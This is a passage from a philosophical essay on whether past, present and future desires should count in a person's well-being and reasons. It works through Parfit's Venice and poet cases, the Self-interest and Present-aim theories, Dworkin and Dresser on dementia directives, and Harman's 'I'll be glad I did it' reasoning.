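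Any weight above zero also goes beyond strict concurrence. Suppose that Gary, at twenty-one, wanted to live in Japan later whether or not he still cared about it. Living there at thirty doesn't make him better off at thirty or improve his early twenties. But if satisfied attitudes about other times add to the value of a life, his old wish may still give him some reason to go.

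## Whether past desires still count

Gary has lost his wish, but it might still give him some reason to go to Japan. Parfit used two cases like his against the Self-interest Theory, the view that each person has most reason to do what is best for them over their whole life. Some people who hold this view think that what is best for someone is the satisfaction of their desires, and that a desire counts equally whenever they have it. Parfit argued that these people seem committed to saying that someone should try to fulfil desires they gave up long ago.

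### Venice and the poet

For fifty years, someone wants above all for Venice to be saved and to be one of the people who save it. They work for the cause and pay regularly into a preservation fund. Then they become absorbed in a new passion and stop caring what happens to the city. The money could instead buy things they want now. Do they still have a reason to pay?

The other case is Parfit's own. From age seven to twenty-four, he wanted most of all to be a poet. He knew other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. As an older man he had no desire to write poems, though he thought poetry as worthwhile as ever. He asks whether the old desire gives him a reason to try to write some anyway.

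The argument depends on the fact that neither desire was conditional on its own persistence. If the young Parfit had wanted to be a poet only for as long as poetry appealed to him, his change of career would not have frustrated that desire, and a desire theorist could ignore it.

Past desires often seem irrelevant, perhaps because many wishes that people have dropped were conditional. Brandt gives the example of a six-year-old who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday with a roller-coaster ride. Hardly any parent would plan for this, but a six-year-old's wish would almost never extend to a future in which he has come to hate roller coasters. Choo has a more convincing example of an unconditional desire. He wants to be taking care of his wife when he is old, whether or not he still wants to by then.

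Parfit also made sure both cases were about a living person. Some desire theorists accept that events after someone's death can be bad for them. On one version of the theory, which counts only desires about one's own life, the destruction of Venice would be bad for a dead person who had spent fifty years trying to save it, because their life's work would have been in vain. It would not be bad for someone who had merely hoped the city would survive. But the dead have no decisions to make, so only a living person can ask whether to act on a desire they used to have.

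### Fifty years against five

Parfit points out that if longer-lasting desires count for more, a person near the end of their life may have more past desire to satisfy than present and future desire. He gives no figures, but suppose each of the two desires about Venice had a strength of 10 for fifty years. The new passion has a strength of 30 and will last for the five years the person has left.

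| How duration counts | Two desires about Venice | New passion |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the years | 2 × 10 × 50 = 1,000 | 30 × 5 = 150 |
| By the square root of the years | 2 × 10 × √50 ≈ 141 | 30 × √5 ≈ 67 |
| Not at all | 2 × 10 = 20 | 30 |

The past desires outweigh the new passion by a wide margin in the first row. They still outweigh it in the second, where each extra year adds less than the one before. The new passion outweighs them only if duration makes no difference.

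These figures assume that the payments would decide whether Venice survives, which is unlikely. If further payments raised the city's chances by a tenth, the expected satisfaction in the first row would be 100, and the person should spend the money on the new passion. If they raised its chances by a fifth, it would be 200, and the person should keep paying. A temporally neutral theorist therefore doesn't have to say that everyone in this position should keep contributing, but does have to say that some people should, and that stopping would be irrational for them, even though they no longer care about Venice and never will again.

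The poet's case is harder for the theorist to accept, because Parfit would have to spend his own time doing something he no longer wants to do. If all unconditional desires count equally, seventeen years of wanting to be a poet give him a strong reason to write poems, which most people would find hard to believe. If the theorist instead says that Parfit may ignore the desire because it is past, then it matters when a person has a desire. Parfit asks why, in that case, people must give full weight to what they will want in ten years, since they don't want that now either.

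### Losing a desire without changing one's mind

One reply is that people are free to ignore a past desire if they lost it by changing their mind about what is worth wanting. This would explain why the wishes of the dead seem to matter more than the abandoned wishes of the living, since people who die with a wish never decided against it.

Parfit thinks this reply is plausible for desires that rest on a value judgement. If someone worked to save Venice because they thought great cities were worth preserving, and they no longer think so, the reason for the old desire has gone. He makes an exception for changes the person regards as a corruption. He gives the example of poets whose judgement fails, so that they choose worse poems for each new edition of their selected works.

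The reply creates a problem about the future, because people can foresee that they will hold values they now reject, and the Self-interest Theory requires them to give those values full weight. It also doesn't cover desires that fade. There are far more things worth caring about than one person can care about, so people shift their concern from one to another without judging that the new one matters more. Parfit, for example, didn't decide that poetry was unimportant, and the person in the Venice case didn't decide that the city wasn't worth saving.

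If a theorist counts every loss of interest as a "change of mind," the reply becomes the claim that people may ignore desires they no longer have, and the theorist is again treating the date of a desire as important.

### Excluding lapsed desires without a bias against the past

Parfit's two alternatives do not cover every possible rule. Choo lists Bykvist among the philosophers who think people gain nothing when a wish they have abandoned comes true. Bykvist has also argued that a preference theorist can avoid having to satisfy such wishes without excluding them just because they are past.

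Concurrence is one rule that treats past and future desires alike, because it requires only that a desire and its object overlap at some time, whether past, present or future. If a boy of ten wanted to be writing poems at ten, his desire counts in full, as does a seventy-year-old's desire about life at seventy. The boy's wish to be a poet at forty doesn't count, because he no longer had it at forty. A theorist who accepts this rule can therefore say that Parfit has no reason to write poems, without discounting desires just because they are past.

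But concurrence also excludes many desires people have now. Suppose a sixty-year-old strongly wants Venice to survive but expects to lose interest by seventy. Under concurrence, they gain nothing if the city is still standing when they are seventy. They also gain nothing from anything that happens after their death. The Self-interest Theory was meant to give full weight to all of a person's present and future desires, so a theorist who avoids Parfit's dilemma this way has to give up part of that aim.

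### When the benefit would occur

Anyone who thinks that past desires count has to explain when satisfying them benefits the person. Suppose that in 2010 someone wants to climb Everest in 2012. During 2011 they come to dislike the idea, but in 2012 circumstances force them to make the climb anyway. It is hard to believe that the climb benefits them in 2012, while they are hating it. On Dorsey's time-of-desire view, it benefits them in 2010, because they wanted it then.

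Like Bradley, Dorsey thinks that something can benefit a person at a given time only if they want it at that time. Of the two dates, only 2010 meets this condition. He adds that desire theorists already accept that people can benefit from things they never experience, so a benefit from something that has not yet happened should seem less strange. On this view, continuing to pay for Venice could make the fifty years of devotion go better than they otherwise would have.

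*Present desire satisfaction and past well-being* reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Bradley describes its example of Lenny, who wants a long kiss. If someone interrupts the kiss halfway through, Lenny was never getting a long kiss, even during the first half. So whether he is getting what he wants at one moment can depend on what happens later. In another example, Paul wants all day to submit a paper by six, and he does. According to the argument, if later events can affect whether Lenny is getting what he wants, Paul's success in the evening can make his morning go better.

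Bradley replies that the cases differ because Lenny is already getting what he wants during the kiss, while in the morning Paul is only going to get what he wants. This is equally true of every earlier time he wanted it.

In an earlier book, Bradley gave the example of Kate, a pianist who practises throughout September for a concert at the end of the month. It seems natural to say that she benefits from her hard work when the concert takes place, but odd to say that the concert makes early September better for her, because then she wouldn't have sacrificed anything. Dorsey answers that she did sacrifice evenings she wanted to spend with her friends, but that if she wanted the concert to succeed even more, it isn't obvious that September was worse for her overall. King (2020) sides with Bradley on the general point, concluding that there is more reason to reject than to accept the idea that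 someone's well-being at one time depends on later events.

Another case makes the time-of-desire view look worse. Someone at thirty wants never to get Alzheimer's disease. They develop it at fifty in one life and at seventy-nine in another, and die at eighty in both. The desire ends when the disease begins, so it is frustrated for twenty years in the first life and forty-nine in the second. If we count only this desire, the life with thirty years of dementia comes out better. Dorsey points out that nearly everyone who wants to avoid the disease also wants to have it for as short a time as possible, and that patients often suffer from it. He is willing to accept the result for someone of whom neither is true. That is consistent, but few people would choose the first life because the desire is frustrated for less time.

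### Past benefits and present reasons

If satisfying an old desire can improve someone's past, people may have reason to do things they don't want to do. Suppose someone wanted yesterday to play the organ today, whatever they might feel when the time came, and this desire had a strength of 10. Today they have a desire not to play, with a strength of 1. Playing would give them greater total desire satisfaction over their whole life, yet it is hard to believe that they have most reason to play.

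Dorsey answers by separating how well a life goes from what a person has reason to do. Playing might improve their life, but self-interest gives them a reason to pursue only present and future benefits. In his time-travel example, you could read a book of knock-knock jokes tomorrow or send it back to yourself at twelve, when you would have laughed harder. Someone who thinks that only pleasure is good could still keep the book for tomorrow, if they think people should care more about their future than their past. Dorsey doesn't say whether people should. He argues only that caring more about the future is compatible with the time-of-desire view. *Prudence and past selves* (2017) later argues that past benefits are possible in at least two ways, and that traditional accounts of prudence cannot easily accommodate them.

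In the poet example, this answer implies that writing poems now would benefit the boy Parfit used to be, but Parfit has no reason to write them. The theorist avoids the implausible advice that he should write them by treating past and future benefits differently. So, as Parfit said, the theorist still needs to explain why the present and the future should count equally.

The answer also has an odd consequence for planning. Suppose the six-year-old wants to ride a roller coaster at fifty, regardless of what he wants by then, and that at fifty he will be indifferent. Dorsey thinks the boy's father has a reason to arrange the ride now, because doing so benefits the boy now. But if the father waits until his son is forty-nine, the ride can benefit only a boy in the past, so the father no longer has that reason, even though his son would have the same ride at the same age either way.

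Choo agrees with Dorsey that a person must have the desire when they benefit, but adds the philosopher Eden Lin's principle that nobody can receive a benefit until everything required for it has happened. For example, a scholar whose university will approve their tenure next month does not have tenure today. In the Everest case, the climb has not happened in 2010 and the desire is gone by 2012, so the climber never benefits. The same reasoning excludes the desires about Venice and poetry.

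Dorsey objects that Lin's principle would put the benefit at a time when the person no longer cares. Choo replies that the principle only rules out times when a person could benefit, and doesn't imply that they benefit at any time. This answers the objection, but defenders of the time-of-desire view can still reject the principle, since they believe a person can benefit from something before it happens. Choo's argument will persuade mainly those who already found it odd that a climb in 2012 could improve someone's life in 2010.

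### What people owe their earlier selves

A person might have a reason to respect an old desire even if doing so brings them no benefit. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) argues that people sometimes owe something to their past selves. He proposes that people make decisions using a weighted average of their past, present and future values, and he rejects the claim that past values should always have zero weight.

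Pettigrew doesn't rely on Brandt's example of a sceptic who asks for a priest on his deathbed, because he suspects that fear has tempted the man to act against values he still holds. If so, the man's present values already tell him not to send for the priest. Pettigrew compares him with Brenda, an atheist who is deeply moved by Michelangelo's *Pietà* on a trip to the Vatican and converts. On her way home she is fatally injured in a car accident, and she asks for a priest. Most of us would accept her request, even though she was an atheist for far longer than she has been a believer. This suggests that we are uneasy about the sceptic because we doubt that he has really changed.

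Pettigrew's own argument begins with Roshni, whose grandmother worked long hours to pay for her daughter's schooling, and later gave up painting and country walks to teach Roshni. Her grandmother has died, but Roshni knows she wanted her to go to university. It seems reasonable for Roshni to take this into account, even if it tips a close decision. Pettigrew then describes Blandine, who spent years preparing to be a musician. She gave up time with friends to practise, and to study so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago her values changed, and she now wants to study particle physics. Her earlier work at school has earned her a university place, just as some friends invite her to join a band. Pettigrew thinks she may give some weight to the wishes of the past selves who made those sacrifices.

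The two cases differ because Roshni's grandmother never gave up her wish and Blandine did. Pettigrew replies that we can think of Blandine as a series of selves, each of whom kept her values for as long as she existed. But the more separate these selves are, the less clear it is that serving an earlier one is in Blandine's own interest, and the more it resembles a moral duty to somebody else. If she is one person throughout, she made the sacrifices herself, and it seems that she can release herself from any obligation they created. Dorsey suggests that people should cooperate with their past projects because they expect their future selves to cooperate with their present ones, but this faces a similar difficulty.

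Pettigrew also argues that people are sometimes obliged to respect past wishes. Under his Beneficiary Principle, someone who has justly benefited from certain kinds of sacrifice must give some weight to the preferences of the person who made the sacrifice. The philosopher Robert Nozick objected to a related principle, arguing that nobody can throw books into people's houses and then demand payment. Pettigrew answers that an obligation can exist even if nobody may enforce it, and that people have some obligations they never agreed to, such as helping a drowning child.

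Pettigrew admits that this comparison is imperfect, since everyone should want to save the child anyway. He therefore imagines a group of captives who take turns making decisions for everyone. The captive whose turn it is should consider what the others want, and Pettigrew compares this with the way control of a life passes from earlier selves to later ones. However, the other captives have to live with each decision, while Blandine's earlier selves do not.

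The principle also supports fewer past desires than one might expect. Pettigrew says that the obligation is weaker when a person didn't seek the benefit and cannot give it up, and an education acquired by an earlier self is such a benefit. In the Venice case, the fifty years of payments were a sacrifice, but they helped the city, not the person who has now lost interest. The young Parfit's wish to be a poet creates no obligation either, unless he gave something up and the older Parfit gained from it. The obligation on this view depends on who made a sacrifice and who benefited, so the principle doesn't show that past desires count simply because someone once had them.

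### Instructions written before dementia

When a patient with dementia has left written instructions, other people must decide whether the patient's past desires still count. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed such a case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). A medical student had described Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. She enjoyed her peanut-butter-and-jelly sandwiches and liked reading mysteries, although she jumped from place to place in the book. Dworkin imagined that, before she became ill, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has such an illness, and a simple treatment would let her go on as before.

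Concurrence favours treating Margo, since she enjoys her life and no longer has the wish she wrote down. But she meant the instruction for this situation, so it was not conditional on her still agreeing with it. She lost the ability to understand the question, which is not a change of mind in Parfit's sense. If the wishes of the dead still count because the dead never rejected them, Margo's seem to count for the same reason.

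Dworkin defends following the document. He distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal or avoiding pain, from critical interests, which concern what makes one's life good as a whole. Someone may think that a long period of dependence at the end would spoil their life, however pleasant it was. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so her earlier view is the only one she has. Dworkin also thinks autonomy is the right to shape one's own life according to one's values. A competent patient can exercise this right by making a new decision, but Margo can't, so her old decision stands. He allows that there may be other good reasons to treat her, but says that doing so would violate her autonomy.

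Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She doubts that most people care as much as Dworkin supposes about giving their lives an overall shape, since many take things as they come. People who write these instructions may also know little about dementia. They may expect misery and never consider that they could be content. A patient who refuses treatment today can talk to a doctor and reconsider, but Margo cannot revise her document to reflect how her life has turned out. Dresser thinks Margo's present interests should take priority, and that the law may protect them against her earlier choice.

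Dresser's point about information is strong, because an instruction based on false beliefs about dementia may not express what the person would have wanted for the life they actually have. But some people who have cared for a happy, confused parent have written that they would not want even that for themselves. In their case, the disagreement is about whether a person's view of their whole life still has authority when they can no longer hold it.

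Suppose that, in the reverse of Margo's case, someone wrote for religious reasons that doctors must always prolong their life. They now have severe dementia, are in constant distress, and fight every attempt to treat them. On Dworkin's account, their critical interests and earlier decision both favour continuing treatment. Many people who would follow Margo's document would hesitate here, which suggests that they give some weight to what a patient wants now, even when the patient can no longer judge their life as a whole.

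It is also unclear how far the earlier person can speak for the later one. Parfit argued, in work that Pettigrew draws on, that being the same person often matters less than psychological connectedness, the overlap of memories, beliefs and other mental states. Severe dementia destroys much of that overlap. The weaker the connection, the more Margo's instruction resembles refusing treatment for somebody else, and few people think anyone may do that to a contented patient with a treatable illness.

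## Whether present desires take priority

Parfit pointed out that if people may ignore desires they no longer have, they may perhaps also ignore desires they don't have yet. Only the desires they have when they act would then give them reasons.

### Two theories about reasons

According to the Self-interest Theory, people should do what is best for their life as a whole. According to its rival, the Present-aim Theory, each person has most reason to do whatever would best achieve the aims they have at the time. Parfit describes three versions of the Present-aim Theory.

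In the instrumental version, no desire is irrational, and the only question is how to fulfil the desires a person has. David Hume held a view of this kind. In his best-known example, it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger. The deliberative version is based instead on what the person would want, at the time of acting, if they knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. The critical version, which Parfit prefers, adds that some desires are irrational however well informed the person is. Its supporters can also hold that people are irrational if they lack certain desires, such as a concern for the needs of others.

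Parfit imagines a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to those he will have on any future Tuesday. He would rather have a painful operation next Tuesday than a much less painful one on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, and he knows that when Tuesday comes he will mind the pain as much as anyone would. On the instrumental version, he has most reason to book the operation for Tuesday. The deliberative version has the same result, unless clear thinking would rid him of the preference. On the critical version, he has no good reason to choose Tuesday, because the day on which a pain occurs is no reason to prefer it to a milder one.

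The Present-aim Theory counts all of a person's present desires, including those about the rest of their life, so it does not imply that people should care only about the present moment. In terms of the attitude matrix, it counts the current self's whole row, including the now-for-then preferences. Suppose someone in agony can press a button that stops the pain at once but brings it back a few minutes later for fifty years. If only their present state of mind mattered, they should press it. The theory supports pressing it only if that is what they most want, all things considered, which hardly anyone would.

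### What a person has reason to do, and what is good for them

Both theories are about reasons for acting, not about what is good for a person. Applying the Self-interest Theory requires a separate account of what is good for a person, which could be hedonism, the desire theory or an objective theory. The Present-aim Theory can do without one, because people want many things besides their own good.

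Parfit gives the example of choosing to die painfully to save several other people. He supposes that this is what he most wants, and that if he had let them die, he would not have been haunted by remorse and the rest of his life would have been well worth living. On the Present-aim Theory, he does what he has most reason to do, even though it is much worse for him. So even if present desires take priority when people decide what to do, it doesn't follow that satisfying those desires makes their lives go better.

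The Present-aim Theory may not give enough guidance to someone who acts on another person's behalf. Suppose a woman of forty asks a financial adviser to help her spend her pension savings on a boat. If the theory is true, she may have most reason to buy the boat, but the adviser's reasons depend on the adviser's own aims. If the adviser aims to carry out her instructions, what she wants today settles the matter. If the adviser aims to do what is best for her, the adviser needs a theory of well-being, including a rule about timing, and the Present-aim Theory doesn't provide one.

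Parfit describes a critical version of the present-aim theory on which people should give equal weight to all parts of their loved ones' lives. A parent who accepted it could put their own present aims first without giving the same priority to their child's present wishes. Similarly, an argument that people may act on their current desires does not by itself justify fixing an AI's objective to those desires.

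### The appeal to full relativity

Parfit's first objection to the Self-interest Theory is that it gives one desire, the desire that one's own life go well, authority over all others. He thinks an artist who most wants to produce a masterpiece, or a scientist who most wants to make a fundamental discovery, need not be less rational than someone who most wants their own life to go well.

A defender of the theory can reply that reasons keep their force over time, so if you will have a reason later to fulfil your later desires, you have that reason now. Parfit answers with what he calls the appeal to full relativity, which we can set out in six steps.

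1. On the Self-interest Theory, a person may ignore a desire because it belongs to somebody else.
2. A reason can therefore be relative to a person. It can be a reason for whoever has the desire without being a reason for everyone.
3. The word "I" picks out one person among many in the same way that "now" picks out one time among many. Anyone making a decision is asking "What shall I do now?", which contains both words.
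4. So if a reason can be relative to a person, it can also be relative to a time. It can be a reason for someone while they have a desire, without being a reason for them earlier or later.
5. A person may therefore ignore, now, a desire that is not theirs now.
6. The Self-interest Theory forbids this, because it requires people to give full weight to the desires they will have later. Its defenders must give up either the theory or the first step.

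Giving up the first step doesn't save the Self-interest Theory. If people may not ignore a desire just because it is someone else's, they have to consider everyone's desires, and the theory becomes an impartial morality. The table shows why Parfit calls the theory a hybrid. The table leaves out critical versions of the Present-aim Theory that require some concern for other people or for the future.

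| Theory | May you ignore other people's desires? | May you ignore your own desires from other times? |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial morality | No | No |
| Self-interest Theory | Yes | No |
| Present-aim Theory | Yes | Yes |

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick noticed a parallel between people and times. When a moralist asks an egoist to help a stranger, the egoist can ask why they should give weight to aims that are not theirs. That reply lets a present-aim theorist ask the egoist why they should give weight now to aims that are not theirs now. If the egoist answers that a reason at one time is a reason at every time, the moralist can use the same reasoning to argue that a reason for one person is a reason for every person.

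The argument's weaker conclusion is that reasons can be relative to times, which is enough to refute the claim that every reason keeps its force. Its stronger conclusion is that reasons must be relative to both people and times if they are relative at all, so any theory with the middle row's pattern is wrong. The stronger conclusion depends heavily on the third step, and Parfit himself says that people and times are only formally alike.

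The philosopher David Brink (2010) argues in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* that people have a reason to be neutral between times in their own lives that they don't have for being neutral between different people's lives. Someone who puts up with unpleasant dental treatment to avoid worse trouble later benefits from their own sacrifice, while someone who makes a sacrifice for a stranger gets nothing back unless the stranger repays them.

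One could object that today's self makes the sacrifice while a later self gets the benefit. Brink replies that once we divide people into selves, it is hard to know where to stop. A self that lasts only an instant can't carry out a plan or receive anything later. Longer selves overlap, so the same afternoon belongs to this week's self, this year's self and many others, and nothing determines which of them is owed the benefit. He thinks it makes more sense to treat the whole person as the one who acts, with the present self acting on that person's behalf as an official acts on behalf of a nation.

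This is a good answer to the charge that the Self-interest Theory is arbitrary. But it doesn't show that people who put their present aims first are irrational, because someone may care about a thing more than about getting a benefit in return. A person who dies to save others, for example, gets nothing back. What counts as compensation is also less clear when someone's ideals change. If a young radical gives up a cause for a comfortable middle age, the older self will be glad of the comfort, but the young radical may think it worthless.

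### Nagel's young man

Parfit discusses a case from Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). A young man values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions. He believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity instead. Nagel thinks the man could respond in two ways. He may be so sure that his future values are worthless that he refuses to give them any weight. Or he may treat both sets of values as preferences, under the principle "Live in the life-style of your choice", and take care not to spoil his chances of becoming respectable.

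The Self-interest Theory, combined with the desire theory of well-being, requires the second response. Suppose the young man wants to sign a political petition, with a strength of 10, and his conservative older self would wish, with a strength of 15, that he hadn't. If we ignore how long each desire lasts, whether he should sign depends on how likely he is to change. At a probability of 80 percent, the expected regret is 12, and he shouldn't sign. At 60 percent it is 9, and he should. He may discount his later values because they are uncertain, but not because he thinks they are contemptible, and whether the petition is right doesn't affect the calculation.

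Parfit thinks this is clearly irrational. If the young man believes that some values are better justified than others, he can't give what he considers worthless the same weight as what he considers worthwhile. Parfit compares values with beliefs. Nobody can honestly say, "This is true, but I don't believe it," though a person can honestly say that something is true even if they used to doubt it and may doubt it again. People have to treat their present beliefs as true in a way they don't have to treat their past or future ones. He concludes that a rational person must likewise give priority to the values and ideals they hold now.

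One might object that the young man is not favouring the present. He thinks that status is worthless at any age, so he is appealing to a timeless standard. Nagel describes the first response this way. Parfit agrees that the young man is trying to follow values that are valid at all times, but points out that the best he can do is follow the ones he now believes to be valid.

### Growing wiser, and getting worse

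People often expect their judgement to improve with experience. If it will, it seems they should give their future ideals more weight than their present ones, which would count against the Present-aim Theory. Parfit answers that someone who foresees a particular change of mind and thinks the new view will be better justified has in effect already changed their mind. If the young man believes his older self will be right about security, he already believes that security matters.

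This answer works only if the person knows what they will come to think, because they can't adopt a view whose content they don't know. Someone may trust that they will judge better at fifty without knowing what they will conclude. That present belief still gives them a reason to put off irreversible decisions. A present-aim theorist can accept this, since the reason comes from what the person believes and wants now.

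Other people expect their values and judgement to get worse, since ideals fade and judgement often declines with age. Someone who thinks this has happened to them should give more weight to what they used to value. But Parfit points out that such a person still believes what they used to believe, even if they care less about it, so they too are acting on a present belief.

A sceptical argument for treating all one's opinions equally, whatever their date, is that it can seem arrogant to assume one's present opinions are right when one disagreed with them ten years ago and expects to disagree with them again. Parfit takes this argument seriously, but he thinks it proves more than a defender of the Self-interest Theory wants. Suppose a young radical expects to be conservative at forty-five. If he has no reason to think he is more likely to be right now than he will be then, he may also have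 no reason to think he is more likely to be right than other sensible people. He should then listen to his older self and equally to thoughtful people of forty-five who are still radicals. He should give weight to the values of everyone who is as likely to be right as he is if the sceptical argument works, and follow his own present values if it fails. Either way, he should not give equal weight to all his own opinions and none to anybody else's.

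A defender could reply that the older self will know this life better than any stranger. That is a reason to take the older self's views seriously about some things, such as whether the young man will miss having children. But it treats those views as evidence about the young man's life, and an old friend's views might be even better evidence.

### Being true to a whole life

*Prudence and Authenticity* (Brink 2003) discusses the objection that prudence makes people inauthentic, because it requires them to hold back from pursuing their present ideals for the sake of ideals they don't yet have. Brink answers that being authentic means being true to oneself. Because a self lasts for a whole life, he argues, people must be true to all their reasonable ideals, including future ones.

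In a later chapter, Brink works out what this requires. He points out that people's future ideals usually depend partly on what they do now, so they can often avoid a conflict by living in a way that keeps their present ideals alive, provided those ideals are worthwhile. If a conflict is unavoidable, what the person should do depends on the merits of the ideals. When the later ideal is better, the person has no reason to act on the present one, even if they can't see this yet. When both are worthless, they should look for a third.

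The hardest cases are those in which both ideals are good. For example, a young athlete may have to give up education and risk their health to reach the top of their sport, and later want professional and personal success. Brink recommends accommodating both ideals where possible and, in general, keeping later options open. If the person can't accommodate both, they can settle for modest success in each, or choose between them by something like a coin toss. Brink admits that neither option is attractive.

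Brink's view is less opposed to Parfit's argument than it first appears. Brink thinks an ideal's merit decides whether it counts, so no one has to give weight to a worthless ideal just because they will hold it one day. A strict desire theorist can't accept this. And the young man can use only his present judgement to decide which of his future ideals are reasonable. Brink and Parfit disagree about ideals that he respects but doesn't share. If he thinks a secure family life is a fine thing, though not for him at present, Brink would have him leave room for it. Parfit's comparison with belief gives him no reason to refuse. The appeal to authenticity adds little for anyone who thinks being authentic means acting on what one sincerely accepts at the time.

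In one of Parfit's examples, a young Russian nobleman with socialist ideals will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. Because he fears that his ideals may fade, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a corrupted later self and not as him. Brink doubts that a change of ideals could make the nobleman a different person, at least if he takes part in the change and nobody manipulates him into it.

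The nobleman has to act on his present convictions because he can't regard as true what he thinks is false. His wife, however, can see his earlier and later views as two opinions of the same man, and the nature of belief doesn't require her to side with the earlier one. Her reasons for siding with it would come from her own values, if she shares his socialism, or from her promise, if she thinks she must keep it. So the argument for giving priority to one's present values does not, by itself, apply to anyone who acts for someone else.

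### Plans that undo themselves

Nagel also had a more practical objection to basing reasons on present desires. According to MacIntosh (2001) in *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons*, Nagel thought it absurd that a person could have reason to do something now that they will later have reason to undo. For example, someone might plant a garden this year knowing they will want to dig it up next year to make room for a car. If reasons depended only on present desires, a person might also have no reason to prepare for something they know they will want to do.

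Parfit admits that people who always follow their present aims can achieve less over time, and gives his own untidiness as an example. Suppose not tidying up saves someone 2 units of effort each day, but each day's mess adds 1 unit of effort on every later day. Over ten days, they save 20 units and spend 45 extra, so they end up 25 units worse off than if they had tidied every day. Yet if they care each day only about that day, not tidying is always their best choice. Other people could also profit from someone who keeps reversing their own plans.

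Parfit replies that the Present-aim Theory is about what a person has reason to do at each time, and at each time the untidy person succeeds. He adds that a defender of the Self-interest Theory is in a weak position to object. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by being selfish, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are selfish than if neither is. If doing worse over time refutes the Present-aim Theory, doing worse as a group should refute the Self-interest Theory. This reply works well against an egoist, but it doesn't show that undoing one's own plans is harmless, and a moralist who rejects both theories can still use the objection. In practice, people avoid much of the problem because they want to have a successful life later, and that present desire gives them a reason to tidy up.

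MacIntosh makes the more ambitious argument that a person's present preferences limit how those preferences can rationally change. The person should keep or drop a preference depending on which would better serve its aim. For example, a man who wants to be attractive to women should lose that desire if having it makes him unattractive. A rational person's earlier and later values therefore can't conflict in the ways that would cause the trouble Nagel describes.

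This makes the theory consistent largely by treating many ordinary changes in desire as irrational. Someone who works to save Venice and then loses interest makes the city's survival less likely, so on MacIntosh's rule they should have gone on caring. But people's values also change because they have children, fall ill or become absorbed in something else, and these changes are hard to see as mistakes in reasoning. The theory still needs an account of what such people have reason to do.

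A critical present-aim theorist could instead hold that everyone is rationally required to care about their own future. This would give the untidy person a reason to tidy up even if they didn't care about tomorrow. But the more desires a theorist requires, the less the theory depends on what people actually want. *Parfit's P* (Pettit and Smith, 1997) describes the Present-aim Theory as a class of theories, and notes that Parfit rejects some critical versions but does not reject several others. One version he rejects requires everyone to care about their own interests above all else, which makes it equivalent to the Self-interest Theory. Until a theorist lists the required desires, it is unclear how much priority present desires have.

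The same flexibility helps the Present-aim Theory answer an objection from morality. In *Why Should I Be Moral?*, Hooker (1986) argues that moral requirements give people reasons whatever they currently want, and that the theory is therefore false. This counts against the instrumental version and probably the deliberative one, but a critical version can allow for such reasons by requiring people to care about morality. In his later book *On What Matters*, Parfit argued against all forms of subjectivism, the family of views that base reasons on desires. Smith thinks those arguments fail (*Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*).

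### Values and tastes

The comparison with belief covers only desires that rest on a view about what is worth wanting, and many desires don't. Parfit loves cold showers and other people hate them, and he thinks nobody is making a mistake. Suppose someone who hates cold showers knows they will love them at sixty, and is designing the bathroom they will use then. They don't think their later taste will be wrong, so they can plan for it without giving weight to anything they consider worthless.

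Only the appeal to full relativity, which applies to desires of every kind, could justify this person in still ignoring the later taste. But Brink's reply is strongest here, because the same person will pay for the bathroom and enjoy the showers. The comparison with belief also leaves open what to do about interests that change without a change of mind. Someone who cares about politics now and expects to care more about gardening at sixty may think both are worth caring about.

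Nagel's young man is harder to classify than Parfit's discussion suggests. His contempt for status sounds like a value, but his enjoyment of risk may be only a taste. If he thinks it will be a mistake to want security later, he has a reason to resist that desire, but if he just doesn't want security yet, the argument about values is no objection to his starting a pension.

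## Future desires, and all desires counted equally

Someone who starts a pension before they care about security gives some weight to what they will want later. We could go further and decide by later desires alone. A forty-year-old choosing a home for their old age would then ask only which home they will be pleased with at seventy. This is appealing because the later self has to live with the result and usually knows more about it.

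### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often make decisions by predicting what they will later be glad they did. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes choosing between working on a paper and going out to a movie. She realised she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. That seems sensible, but a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can reason in the same way. If she has a child now, she will love the child and be glad she did, yet it doesn't seem to follow that she should.

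Harman considers only gladness that is reasonable and does not come from misleading evidence. This excludes some easy cases. A drug might make someone feel pleased with choices that are ruining their life, or misleading evidence might convince an explorer that a wasted trip was worthwhile. The young mother's gladness meets both conditions. She may admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and that she would have loved a later child just as much, but she can still reasonably be glad that her actual child exists.

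Harman thinks the reasoning relies on the unstated principle that you should have a preference now if you reasonably expect to have it later, it will be reasonable then, and you will be no worse informed or worse at judging. A similar principle about beliefs is more plausible, because beliefs always aim at the truth, so a well-informed later self is like an expert. Preferences have no such fixed aim. What a person can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom they love, and that changes. At fourteen, the girl doesn't yet love the child she might have, so she has no attachment that could justify choosing the harder life. She would come to love the child, and be glad of her choice, as a result of making it.

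Harman applies the same reasoning to parents deciding whether their deaf baby should have a cochlear implant. If they decide against it, deafness may shape their child's friendships, interests and character, and years later both the parents and the child may be glad of the decision. Harman thinks this gladness would be reasonable, but that it doesn't show the parents should refuse the implant, because they don't yet love the person their baby would become. She also believes that being deaf is worse than being hearing, which she admits is controversial, but her objection to inferring the right choice from later gladness doesn't depend on that belief.

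The girl will be glad whatever she does. If she waits, she will love the child she has later, so the same reasoning supports both having a baby now and waiting. Concluding only that both choices are reasonable would avoid this contradiction, but Harman rejects that weaker conclusion too, because the girl's life would go much better if she waited, and she can see that at fourteen.

The reasoning works in the case of the paper Harman is writing because her gladness the next day is a sign that working was the better choice by standards she already accepts. She leaves open what to say when someone would be glad to have acted and would regret not acting. None of her examples shows that such a person should not act, but she thinks they give some reason for caution.

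### Comparing the right futures

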